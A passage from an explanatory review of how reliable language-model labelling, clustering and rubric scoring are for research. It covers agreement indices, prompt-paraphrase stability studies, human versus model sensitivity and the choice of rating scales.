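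$$\text{ARI} = \frac{3 - 3 \cdot 7/15}{(3+7)/2 - 3 \cdot 7/15} = \frac{1.6}{3.6} = 0.44.$$

In a third run the model keeps the three original groups but files E, a recycling paper, under anodes. This puts 4 pairs together, 2 of them as in the first run, and the index is $1.2/2.7$, again 0.44. The same score can therefore mean a different level of detail or a misfiled paper. The pairs from the first run distinguish the two cases. In the second run all 3 of those pairs are still together, which can only happen if the model merged whole groups. In the third run, one of the 3 is split between two groups.

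Measures that only check whether each group is uniform can reward splitting papers into many small groups. *AgenticScholar* (2026), a paper on organising research literature, points out that a rival method's many groups of two papers can inflate its accuracy. If every paper gets its own group, every group is perfectly uniform. A simple safeguard is to report the number of groups next to the score. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) does this by dividing the model's number by the experts' number. Models and experts often differ in how finely they divide a topic. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared model-built topic hierarchies with those in 72 published surveys, and only 2 of the 72 surveys had a hierarchy whose depth fell within the range of the models' runs.

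The names of the groups seem to be a smaller problem. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, kept the clusters fixed and had OpenAI models name each one, with ten runs per setup. They compared the names using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Dropping an instruction to act as a librarian left the names almost unchanged (average similarity 0.97, where 1 is identical). Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 gave a similarity of about 0.95. Showing the model only the titles of three highly cited papers, which often did not represent the cluster, changed the names the most (0.92).

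Group membership varies much more. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model grouped the same pieces of written feedback five times, and the agreement index between groupings was only 0.52 on one dataset and 0.41 on another. Conventional algorithms such as K-means, which begins from random starting points, have this problem too. *TRACE* (2026), which sorts research activities, reran K-means from three other starts and got an agreement index of 0.27 to 0.31 with its original 56 clusters. Broader groupings were more stable, with about 71 percent of items staying in the same family. *TriTopic* (2026) reports about 0.72 for standard topic-modelling software. These studies group different things, so their results don't show which method is most stable, but they do show that a single run of an algorithm is an unreliable reference.

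A researcher can avoid much of this instability by fixing the list of themes before assigning items to it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer comments, found that a fixed list made later answers more consistent, but warns that the instability may return whenever someone rebuilds the list.

### From a search query to ready-made clusters

In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested how much of the grouping a researcher should leave to the model. They used 100 published reviews that map a research field, many of them in business and management. They reran each review's literature search, which returned a median of 492 papers, and copied the review's descriptions of its clusters (typically five).

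Their reference clusters come from bibliographic coupling, which links two papers by the number of references they share. If $R_i$ is the set of works that paper $i$ cites, the strength of the link is

$$w_{ij} = |R_i \cap R_j|.$$

The Louvain algorithm then looks for clusters of papers with strong links within each cluster and weak links between clusters. The researchers adjusted it until it produced as many clusters as the review did. They repeated the test with a second set of links, which join papers that cite one another.

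The model had to describe each cluster and cite up to ten papers for it, so it never sorted the whole collection. To get a complete grouping, the researchers assigned every paper to the description whose embedding was closest to that of the paper's title and abstract. They compared this grouping with the Louvain clusters.

| Pipeline | What the model receives | Median ARI, shared references | Median ARI, direct citations |
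|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | the search query | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Corpus | all titles and abstracts | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Corpus-select | the same, but it picks papers first and then describes them | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Labeled | all titles and abstracts, sorted by Louvain cluster | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Labeled-select | the same, but it picks papers first | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ranked | the ten best-connected papers of each Louvain cluster | 0.16 | 0.33 |
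| Human | (descriptions from the original reviews) | 0.05 | not tested |

These scores look dismal, partly because of how the index behaves. Suppose there are $k$ clusters of equal size, a share $a$ of the papers lands in the right one, and the rest spread evenly over the others. For a long list the index is then approximately

$$\text{ARI} \approx \left(\frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}\right)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is accuracy corrected for chance, and squaring it makes moderate values small. With five clusters, an index of 0.18 corresponds to about 54 percent of papers in the right cluster, 0.08 to a little over 40 percent, and 0.05 to about 38 percent. Chance alone would give 20 percent. These conversions are rough because real clusters differ in size.

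For the Labeled score, the model had the correct clusters in its prompt, but its descriptions still led to an index of only 0.18. Most of the loss must come from rebuilding a grouping out of a few short descriptions, and because papers with similar abstracts can cite different literature. A fair benchmark for the Corpus score of 0.08 is therefore closer to 0.18 than to 1.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that language models are weak at inferring bibliometric structure from scratch, even when they see the full collection. But the prompt defined the task as bibliographic coupling, and the collection contained only titles and abstracts, so the model had no way to work out which papers shared references. The result supports the advice to let an algorithm compute the clusters and have the model describe them. It is weaker evidence of how well a model groups papers by theme, which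 is what most people would ask it to do.

The same caution applies to the human score of 0.05, because the reviewers described clusters from their own analyses, and the test scored those descriptions against new clusters they had never seen. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez say that the comparison doesn't measure expertise. On BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning even if their wording differs, all six pipelines, including Blind, scored above 0.8 against the human descriptions. A description can therefore resemble an expert's in meaning and still imply quite different groups.

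They also varied the prompt on 20 of the reviews, using a standard version, one that explained bibliographic coupling and one without the search query. (The query is Blind's main input, and they don't explain what Blind received in the third version.) No pipeline's median index moved by more than 0.02 between versions, whereas supplying the clusters raised the median from 0.07 to 0.17 with the standard prompt. This is good evidence that the clusters affect this score more than the wording does, but it doesn't show that the wording has no effect on the groups, since different answers can get equal scores, as they did with the 14 recipe prompts. The prompts also fixed the number of clusters in advance, which removed one of the main ways the answers could differ.

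### Is agreement with an algorithm validation?

When no reference exists, a language model can instead be checked against a second method. Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) based their whole procedure on this comparison in *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling*. They collected 1,519 engineering articles from *PNAS* and used K-means to divide the embeddings of the abstracts into seven clusters. GPT-4o-mini wrote a name and a description for each cluster, then assigned every abstract to one of the descriptions five times, with the abstracts in shuffled order.

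A cluster survived if the model put at least 60 percent of its abstracts back into it. The rest went into another round of K-means. After nine rounds, 16 of 63 clusters had survived, and the leftover abstracts, just under 10 percent, became "Other".

This agreement mostly shows that the two methods are consistent with each other. Both use the same abstracts, and the model wrote its descriptions from the clusters it was checking. If K-means groups papers by a shared vocabulary that cuts across subjects, the model can describe that vocabulary and find the same papers again. Passing the threshold shows that a cluster can be described well enough to recover most of its members. That is useful, but an engineer might still draw the boundaries elsewhere. The procedure also keeps only the clusters on which the two methods agree, so high agreement among the remaining clusters is guaranteed. Rerunning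 K-means from another random start would be a harder test, because it might produce a different set of sixteen clusters.

Smetana and Khazanovich did run an independent check, picking the three best-fitting topics for each of 303 abstracts without seeing the model's labels. The model's topic matched their first choice for 52.5 percent of these abstracts and was among their three choices for 75.9 percent. Random labels would score about 6 and 19 percent, so the topics are clearly meaningful. The labels looked much better when judged by stability, with 96.2 percent of all abstracts receiving the same label in at least three of the five runs. That rule is lenient, since a model that gives an abstract its most frequent label only 80 percent of the time will pass in 94 percent of cases.

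For the water papers, the recovery rate and the blind check gave very different results. An early cluster called "Water Sustainability" recovered only 16.7 percent of its abstracts. After several rounds it had become "Water Purification" and recovered 66.7 percent, which Smetana and Khazanovich present as an example of successful refinement. In the blind check, the model's label matched the first choice for one of the four water abstracts in the sample. Four abstracts are far too few to reject the topic, but the only other evidence for it is that it passed the recovery threshold required of every topic. For Tissue Engineering, the largest topic, the label matched the first choice for 37 percent of the 59 abstracts sampled.

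Some of these misses are unavoidable when a paper belongs to two topics and the model can name only one. Their number is hard to estimate without knowing how often two engineers would choose the same topic.

### Groups made by people

Human-made groups are a more direct reference when people will use the result. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested models against such groups, though with faulty computer-generated texts instead of papers. A language model explained in a sentence or two what was wrong with each of 297 texts from 12 datasets, then grouped the explanations by type of error, with no preset number of types. Human annotators did the same.

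On real errors, the groupings from GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash agreed with the human ones at an index of only 0.13 to 0.17. The same models reached 0.63 to 0.83 on artificial data, which Chirkova and colleagues made by having GPT-4o reword each error in a fixed set many times. Each original error and its rewordings formed a clear group, and the models can evidently find such groups. Real errors can be divided in several reasonable ways, and a model may choose a different one than people do.

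The low score on real data also reflects mistakes made before the grouping. GPT-4o's explanation of the error matched the annotator's for only 66 percent of the texts, so the model and the human were partly grouping different things. This mismatch can't fully explain the low score, because the index was still 0.04 on school mathematics problems, where the explanations matched 88 percent of the time.

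In a pizza-ordering dataset, the model combined the annotator's separate groups for wrong toppings and wrong variables into "Entity Mislabeling", the same kind of merger as in the battery example. The dataset still had the highest index of the twelve, 0.41. If a second annotator had grouped the same texts, their agreement with the first would show whether 0.17 is poor or about as good as anyone can do.

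The prompting method mattered mainly for long lists. When GPT-4o received all the items in one prompt, its index on artificial data fell from 1 with 100 items to 0.05 with 1,000. Newer models can probably handle longer lists. Chirkova and colleagues got steadier results by giving the model one item at a time, along with the groups so far, and having it add the item to a group or start a new one. With this method, the first few items determine which groups exist, so anyone using it should try several item orders.

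### Seven bands from tool to mechanism

If experts define and order the groups beforehand, group names and level of detail are no longer a problem. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, did this for a philosophical dispute in cognitive science about Bayesian models, which describe perception and thought as reasoning from uncertain evidence. Realists believe the brain carries out such computations, while instrumentalists regard the models as useful mathematics. Authors seldom say which view they hold, so a reader has to infer it from their phrasing.

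The scale runs from 0 to 100 in seven bands, from Anti-Realist (0–10) through Agnostic (45–55) to Strong Realism (90–100). The name "Weak Realist" (11–27) is misleading, because passages in that band treat the models as tools and the evidence for realism as insufficient. So the finding that the field is mostly "weakly realist" means that most passages lean towards instrumentalism.

One expert labelled 251 passages. Kucuk and colleagues used 151 to improve the prompt, 50 to check it during development and 50 as a held-out test. An AI agent proposed changes to the prompt and kept those that raised a reliability score, the harmonic mean of Krippendorff's alpha for the bands and a similar coefficient for the numerical scores. The final prompt scored 0.76 on the held-out passages, but the team had also scored earlier versions on them, so the test was not fully independent. Kucuk and colleagues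 present this as validation against the expert, but they don't make clear how much of the score reflects agreement with the expert and how much reflects agreement among the models.

Two earlier prompts had scored higher for bad reasons. With one, the models gave almost every passage the midpoint of its band, which produced a score of 0.81 without distinguishing between passages in the same band. The other named Weak Realist as the default and stated roughly how common each band was. Removing those hints lowered the score by about 0.04. The expert found both problems by reading the prompts and answers, since the scores had risen and so didn't reveal them.

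GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview then used the final prompt to label 6,858 passages from 210 articles. Alpha among the three was 0.76, and two models chose the same band 78 percent of the time.

For the 859 passages whose median label fell in one of the three middle bands, alpha was only 0.16. Part of that drop comes from how alpha is calculated, because it corrects for chance and passages from three neighbouring bands vary little. But the middle bands were also less reliable when measured by the average distance between two models' labels, which doesn't have this problem. When one model chose Agnostic, another model's label was 1.5 bands away on average, compared with 0.25 when the first chose Weak Realist. A single label from the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence of an author's stance.

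### Why averages are steadier than single labels

The models agreed far better about whole articles. Kucuk and colleagues estimated each article's average score separately for each model, and the correlations between models were 0.96 to 0.97. Kendall's tau was 0.75 to 0.81, so two models put 88 to 91 percent of article pairs in the same order.

The improvement comes from errors that cancel. If one model scores a passage too high and the next one too low, the two errors partly disappear in the average. Let $a$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between articles, $q$ the share from real differences between passages of one article, and $e$ the share on which the models disagree. The expected correlation between two models' averages over $n$ passages is then

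$$r_n = \frac{a + q/n}{a + (q + e)/n}.$$

Differences between articles account for 32 percent of the variation, and the reliability coefficient for single scores was 0.80, which gives $a = 0.32$, $q = 0.48$ and $e = 0.20$. The formula gives 0.80 for one passage and 0.98 for 33 passages, the average per article. The observed values are slightly below 0.98, as expected, because some articles have few passages and a model that misreads one author's style may do so throughout the article.

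In 60 percent of the articles, the passages span at least four bands, so an article's average score often combines different stances. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39 points, and articles on higher cognition averaged 30. Both averages fall in the Realism-Sceptical band, to which the models assigned only about 4 percent of passages. Few authors write from that position, so the averages mostly reflect how many realist passages are mixed in with the instrumentalist ones.

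The difference of about 9 points between the two fields is one of the study's main findings, and it depends little on which models score the passages. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 8.5 and 9.1 points. Claude and Gemini both scored passages more than 4 points lower than GPT-5.1, but a shift that affects both fields equally does not change the difference between them.

A bias that affects one field more than the other would not cancel out when the fields are compared, and if all three models shared it, averaging more passages would not remove it. Research on perception mentions neurons and brain areas more often, and the codebook treats mechanistic language as a sign of realism. If the models score passages as more realist because of such words, even where the author makes no claim about mechanisms, they would all overstate the difference between the fields. A second expert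 could test this by labelling passages from both fields without seeing the models' scores.

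## Rewording the prompt while the task stays the same

Most of the prompt comparisons so far changed more than the wording. The four redox prompts also differed in role, rubric and scale, and the two gene prompts were for different tasks. To isolate the effect of wording, a study has to keep the items, model, labels and answer format the same and reword only the task description.

Early experiments found that rewording had large effects. In 2024, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing a prompt changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

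### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie and colleagues turned the comparison into a routine that researchers can run on their own tasks. The result is the Prompt Stability Score, which takes five steps to compute:

1. Divide the prompt into a description of the task and a fixed ending that lists the permitted answers. In one of their tasks, the description asks for the party of the senator who wrote a tweet, and the ending permits only 0 for Democrat and 1 for Republican.
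2. Have a paraphrasing program, PEGASUS, rewrite the description ten times at each of 25 temperature settings from 0.1 to 5.0. At low settings the paraphrases stay close to the original. At high settings they drift away from it and can become garbled.
3. Have the language model label the same texts, up to 500 of them, with every paraphrase, in three runs each.
4. For each temperature, compute Krippendorff's alpha with the ten paraphrases as the raters. Redrawing the texts at random 1,000 times gives a confidence interval.
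5. Plot alpha against the temperature.

This temperature controls only the paraphraser. The labelling model's own temperature stays at 0.1 throughout.

A fall in alpha at low temperatures is a warning sign, because those paraphrases usually still mean the same thing as the original prompt. A fall is harmless at high temperatures, which produce garbled prompts that nobody would use. Barrie and colleagues advise reading the paraphrases whenever alpha drops below 0.8 to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

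Labels from two paraphrases also differ because of run-to-run variation. To measure this separately, Barrie and colleagues send the original prompt 30 times and compute alpha across the runs. The expected disagreement $D_e$ should be about the same in both cases, so the gap between the two alphas shows roughly how much disagreement the wording adds:

$$\alpha_{\text{runs}} - \alpha_{\text{wordings}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{wordings}} - D_{\text{runs}}}{D_e}.$$

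If alpha is 0.95 across runs and 0.80 across paraphrases, repetition alone produces 5 percent of the disagreement expected by chance, and rewording raises this to 20 percent.

The main experiments covered twelve labelling tasks on political and news texts with GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date. Alpha across repeated runs was above 0.8 for most tasks. It fell fastest across paraphrases of the prompt when the criterion was vague or the text didn't contain the necessary information. In one of the least stable tasks, the model had to guess whether a person voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out the person's party and ideology. Barrie and colleagues reran the four least stable tasks on a small GPT-4o model. It was steadier overall but did no better than GPT-3.5 on the vote-guessing task, because a better model still can't recover information missing from the profile.

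A flaw in the original prompt may have affected two of the other unstable tasks. The description asks whether a news article is positive or negative, but the fixed ending also permits "neutral". Every paraphrase keeps this conflict, and the model has to resolve it each time. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from the conflict rather than from the criterion or the articles.

The whole test cost about $158 for 3.1 million labels. A random 2 percent of the data, which cost about $3, showed the same basic trends for most tasks, so cost is no reason to skip the check. Using a program to write the paraphrases also stops researchers from testing only the variants they expect to agree.

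### Twenty prompts for one question

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote the variants by hand instead. The main task was to sort 500 questions by whether they ask for a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. Ten of the 20 prompts are formal and ten are conversational. Liu switched off random sampling, so differences in results between prompts should mainly reflect the wording.

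GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 across prompts, averaging 0.718. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, ranged from 0.392 to 0.756. The best prompt for GPT-4o mini tells the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer. The worst asks what kind of answer someone would expect if they asked the question. Few researchers would see a reason to prefer either. Formal prompts averaged slightly higher than the others (0.737 against 0.699), but accuracy varied far more among prompts of the same style.

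Liu calls the stability of labels across equivalent prompts "inter-prompt reliability" and measures it by exact agreement, averaged over all 190 pairs of prompts. For GPT-4o mini, the average was about 0.71. The best and worst prompts differ in accuracy by 0.262, so they must give different labels to at least 26.2 percent of the questions, or 131 of the 500.

In the second task, fact-checking, the models graded 1,200 political statements on PolitiFact's six-step scale, which runs from "true" to "pants on fire". Liu scored each answer by its closeness to the correct grade, from 0 for the opposite end of the scale to 1 for an exact match. GPT-4o mini's average score ranged only from 0.755 to 0.770 across another 20 prompts. Liu concludes that factual knowledge anchors the model's answers, so that it stays "stubborn" even when it is wrong.

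The fact-checking labels changed at least as often as those on the question task, although their average score stayed about the same. When Liu counted only identical grades as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on 46 to 71 percent of the statements. On the question task, GPT-4o mini's agreement averaged 71 percent. The 14 recipe prompts also had nearly equal accuracies, even though some of them led to quite different choices.

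Closeness also gives fairly high scores to uninformative answers. The sample contains equal numbers of all six grades, so if the grades are evenly spaced, a program that always answers "half true" scores 0.70. GPT-4o mini's average of 0.763 is not much better, and Llama's average of 0.709 is barely better. With averages this close to the score for a constant answer, the benefit of a good wording would be hard to see.

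The wider range of accuracies on the questions could also arise because the question prompts only list the six category names, whereas the fact-checking prompts define each grade in a sentence. A question such as "What does NASA stand for?" could reasonably go under abbreviation or description, and the wording of the prompt may determine which one the model chooses. Adding definitions to the question prompts would show whether knowledge or clear labels explain the difference in range.

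### Voting across prompts

Liu's remedy is to label each item with several prompts and keep the most common label. On the question task, agreement between two labellings by GPT-4o mini rose from 0.71 with one prompt each to nearly 0.9 with votes over five prompts and 0.95 with votes over ten. Some of that gain may come from prompts that appear in both sets. If the sets can overlap, two random sets of ten from a pool of 20 will share five prompts on average, and each shared prompt adds the same label to both votes.

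Why voting steadies the labels is easiest to see with two possible labels. Suppose a share $p$ of all reasonable wordings leads to the right label for some item. A vote over an odd number $k$ of randomly chosen wordings is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, a single prompt is right 70 percent of the time and a vote over five prompts is right 84 percent of the time. Two single prompts agree 58 percent of the time, and two separate votes agree 73 percent of the time.

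If only 30 percent of wordings lead to the right label, voting improves agreement by the same amount, but the chance of a correct label falls from 30 to 16 percent. Voting moves each item towards the label that most wordings produce, even when that label is wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises only if the items that most wordings get right outweigh those that most get wrong. Liu's introduction gives an accuracy gain of about 9 percent with ten prompts, but the results include no figures for it. The gain in agreement is much better documented, though it takes ten prompts per item instead of one.

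### Prompts from thirty authors

Liu wrote all the prompts alone, and acknowledges that this may understate how much real researchers differ. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave the same guidelines to 15 language models and 15 people who had published research on information retrieval. Each person and model wrote three prompts for judging how relevant a passage is to a search query: one asking for a yes or no, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for the better of two passages. The researchers dropped three people and three models whose prompts didn't work, which left 72 of the 90 prompts.

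The researchers then compared three models' judgments with official human labels. For yes-or-no answers and grades, they used Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. For pairs, they counted how often the model chose the more relevant passage in both orders. The table gives the average for each group of prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Judge | Prompts by | Yes or no | Grade 0 to 3 | Pairs |
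|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | models | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.85 (under 0.03) |
| GPT-4o | people | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.37) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | models | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.26) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | people | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.27) |
| Mistral 7B | models | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.06) | 0.57 (0.12) |
| Mistral 7B | people | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.27) |

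With prompts written by people, the standard deviations that Arabzadeh and Clarke report are by far the smallest for grades, yet they describe grades as the most sensitive to the prompt and the other two formats as the least. For the two small models, the small deviations are partly because the grades agreed with the human labels at close to chance level, so a bad prompt could hardly make them less accurate. But GPT-4o's grades were clearly better than chance and still hardly depended on who wrote the prompt.

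Most of the experts' prompts for pairs probably scored higher than their average. If eight of the twelve had scored 0.85 with GPT-4o, like the models' prompts, and the other four only 0.05, the average would be 0.58 and the standard deviation 0.38, almost exactly the published figures. The low average is therefore more likely to come from a few failed prompts than from twelve mediocre ones. A prompt can easily fail under the scoring rule, because it scores zero if it leads the judge to pick the first passage every time. Running each prompt on a few dozen items with known answers would catch such failures.

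Prompts written by models used more uniform language and led to more similar labels. Some studies rely on machine-written variants, such as the redox comparison, where ChatGPT wrote the alternatives. Labels that stay the same across such variants might still change when another researcher writes a prompt from scratch. However, people writing independently may describe relevance differently as well as use different words, so this experiment measures more than the effect of paraphrasing.

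### A more recent model and a longer prompt

A check from October 2026 is closer to current practice. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate 18,797 standard work tasks, such as calculating commissions or dressing wounds, from 0 to 3 by how far existing technology could take them over. A task rated 2 or 3 counts as exposed to automation. They repeated the ratings for 124 countries, but tested changes in wording on a prompt that named no country.

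GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of the long instructions. It changed the wording, the sentence structure and the order of the sections, but kept every label, numerical threshold and consistency rule. The researchers applied the paraphrases to 1,000 tasks, 250 from each level of the original labels. The exposed or not-exposed label matched the original for 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 percent of tasks, and 96 to 98 percent of tasks stayed within one level of their original label.

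Exactly half of the sampled tasks were exposed under the original prompt, so chance alone would give 50 percent agreement. Corrected for chance, the three results are 0.77, 0.74 and 0.69, slightly below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Rewording mostly moved tasks between neighbouring levels, which matters when a task crosses the cut-off between levels 1 and 2. This is tolerable for a study that only needs to separate the clearly automatable tasks from those that clearly are not. But a count of exposed tasks depends on the borderline cases, and 11 to 16 percent of all tasks is a substantial share to have in doubt.

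The paraphrases produced labels that were closer to one another than to the original's. All three labels lay within one level of each other for 99.8 percent of the tasks. The paraphrases may share habits of GPT-5.4's style that the original lacks, much like the model-written relevance prompts. A researcher who compared only the paraphrases would have overestimated how stable the published labels were. Garg and colleagues do not report rerunning the original prompt alongside the paraphrases, so the disagreement includes an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

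Changing the model had a bigger effect than rewording the prompt. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 mini matched the exposed or not-exposed labels for only 75.1 percent of about 18,000 tasks. It tended not to use either end of the scale.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that choices between risky options became steadier with successive generations of GPT models up to GPT-5.6, with a few exceptions among the smaller ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only changing the form of the response still made a noticeable difference. But the newest models also chose almost exactly by expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. There is no such calculation for applying a rubric for "promising" recipes or "exposed" tasks, and GPT-5.6-Luna's choices between recipes did depend on the prompt.

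*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) had several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimate patients' risk of hospitalisation. The effect of the prompt's framing varied by model, and appealing to clinical judgement gave the most stable scores. But asking for clinical judgement may call for different reasoning from asking for logic, so this is weaker evidence about wording than the Atlas check.

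### Does splitting the rubric help?

A natural response to an unstable judgement is to divide it into smaller ones. Instead of asking how good an answer is, a researcher can ask about its accuracy, completeness and clarity separately and add up the results. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this idea at RAND, an American research institute. They compared five ways of using a rubric:

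- **Single rubric.** The model reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items.** The model checks one required element at a time, yes or no, and a program adds up the results. This suits answers with a fixed list of things to mention.
- **Decomposed criteria.** Another model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. A program then combines the scores, using weights fitted to 85 artificial examples.
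- **Rewritten rubric.** A model rewrites the rubric with more structure, detail and examples.
- **Optimised prompt.** A program called DSPy searches for the wording that works best on artificial examples.

Experts had scored all the texts, which were school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average gap between the models' scores and the experts', as a percentage of the length of the scale, so lower is better. Each number is the mean over GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their "mini" versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

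| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Decomposed criteria | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Optimised prompt | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

Decomposed criteria did worse than the single rubric for all five models on both sets of texts, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on the essays. This is possibly because a weighted sum can't express every rule. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal should determine the score, but the reply can still earn points on other subcriteria. Dev and colleagues suggest that the artificial examples used to fit the weights may also have differed from the real texts.

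The list of items helped on the biology answers, mainly with smaller models. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0 to 14.4 percent. Smaller models may miss some required elements when one prompt contains up to 22 of them, while larger models apparently don't. All five models are now old, so the single rubric seems the better default for a current model.

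Arabzadeh and Clarke included UMBRELA, an established prompt that breaks relevance into finer aspects such as trustworthiness, and it did well with all three judges. UMBRELA spells out what to consider but produces a single grade from a single prompt. Its success is not a counterexample, because it doesn't score each aspect separately and add up the scores.

Rewriting the rubrics made little difference on the essays, but on the harmful requests it nearly quadrupled the average error. Four of the five models had almost the same error there, between 43.6 and 43.7 percent. Different models rarely make equally large errors by chance, so perhaps they all gave nearly every reply the same score, or the rewrite changed the scale. Either would be easy to spot by counting how often each score was given, before any comparison with experts.

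Dev and colleagues measured accuracy and ran each method once because they had switched off random sampling. They didn't test whether splitting a rubric makes scores more stable under rewording, which it might do even where it makes them less accurate.

### Unstable models or unclear instructions?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret labels that change when a prompt is reworded. Liu treats the prompt as a measuring instrument that needs calibration, and the effect of its wording as noise. On this view the change is a failure of the model, which should treat two prompts as equivalent when they describe the same task.

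*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) instead attributes much of the sensitivity to the prompts. The study tested ten models on seven tasks, with ten prompt variants in each setting. Prompts with full instructions led to higher accuracy and less variation between variants than minimal prompts that left the task partly implicit. Adding a few worked examples removed most of the sensitivity caused by the minimal prompts.

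This explanation fits several of the results above. Accuracy varied widely across the question prompts with undefined labels, the news prompt contained a contradiction, and the vote-guessing profiles left out the most useful facts. When the instructions leave a choice open, the model has to make it, and small cues in the wording can affect what it chooses. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) therefore separates sensitivity to equivalent prompts from "specification fragility", a model's tendency to break down when the task is vague or incomplete.

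But vague instructions can't explain all of the sensitivity to wording. The Atlas prompt defines each level, and the paraphrases kept all of its rules, yet at least 11 percent of the labels still changed. Some of those tasks may lie on the border between two levels, where more instructions wouldn't help.

Researchers can test the explanation on their own task by measuring agreement across a few paraphrases, adding definitions and examples for the labels the model confuses most, and measuring agreement again. If agreement improves, the original instructions caused at least some of the disagreement. The added text can also shift the labels systematically, so researchers need to compare the revised prompt's labels with reference values again.

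### People given the same changed instructions

If people also change their answers when the instructions change, the models' sensitivity might be less of a defect. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested whether they do, using five openly available models and paid online participants. Both groups rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it. For each version of a prompt, the researchers collected 100 answers per text from every model and ten from people. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, so nobody could notice the change.

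The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of answers under the original and changed instructions. The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. It averaged 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the models, so people appeared less stable.

Small samples explain much of that. If half of all people find a text offensive, two random groups of ten given identical instructions will produce the same count only 18 percent of the time. The standard deviation is more informative, at 0.04 for people and 0.16 for the models. People's divergence was about the same whichever change they saw, while the models' depended heavily on the change. Li and colleagues conclude that people were less sensitive than the models, and this seems the better reading.

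People weren't immune, however. Statistical tests found that their answers shifted significantly after these changes:

- **Offensiveness:** reversing the order of the labels, changing how many labels there were, making the labels stronger or weaker, and asking for a confidence score.
- **Emotion:** misspelling the labels, replacing them with synonyms, and adding a request to be careful.

Li and colleagues' summary that people coped better with misspellings and reversed labels is compatible with this list, because a change can have a detectable effect on people and still affect the models more. Except for the request to be careful, which affected people much more than the models, the changes that significantly affected people were also among those that affected the models most.

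Nearly all of these changes involve the labels or add a new demand. Replacing a conjunction in the question made no significant difference to people in either task. This is a weak test of rewording, though, because the researchers deliberately included changes that had the smallest effects on the models, and this was apparently one of them. They did not test people on full paraphrases like those that moved GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 26 points, so we don't know how much those would affect people's answers, but it is hard to imagine that many people would sort a quarter of the questions differently.

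People and models also gave more similar answers when both had the same instructions. Anyone who uses human labels as reference values should therefore give the model the wording that the human raters saw. Otherwise, some of the disagreement may come from the difference in instructions and be wrongly counted as the model's error.

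## Changing only the rating scale

The Atlas paraphrases varied only the wording around the scale and kept its levels from 0 to 3. The choice of scale usually looks harmless, since a 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 seems equivalent to a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested whether language models use such scales interchangeably.

### One text on four scales

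The study covers the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews, and the toxicity of 5,000 comments posted under news stories, meaning how hateful, insulting or threatening they are. Five models scored every text on 16 scales, which combine three features:

- **Format.** A continuous scale accepts any number within its limits, including decimals. An ordinal scale accepts only whole numbers.
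- **Range.** The scale has 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign.** A signed scale is centred on zero, such as −5 to +5. An unsigned scale has no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

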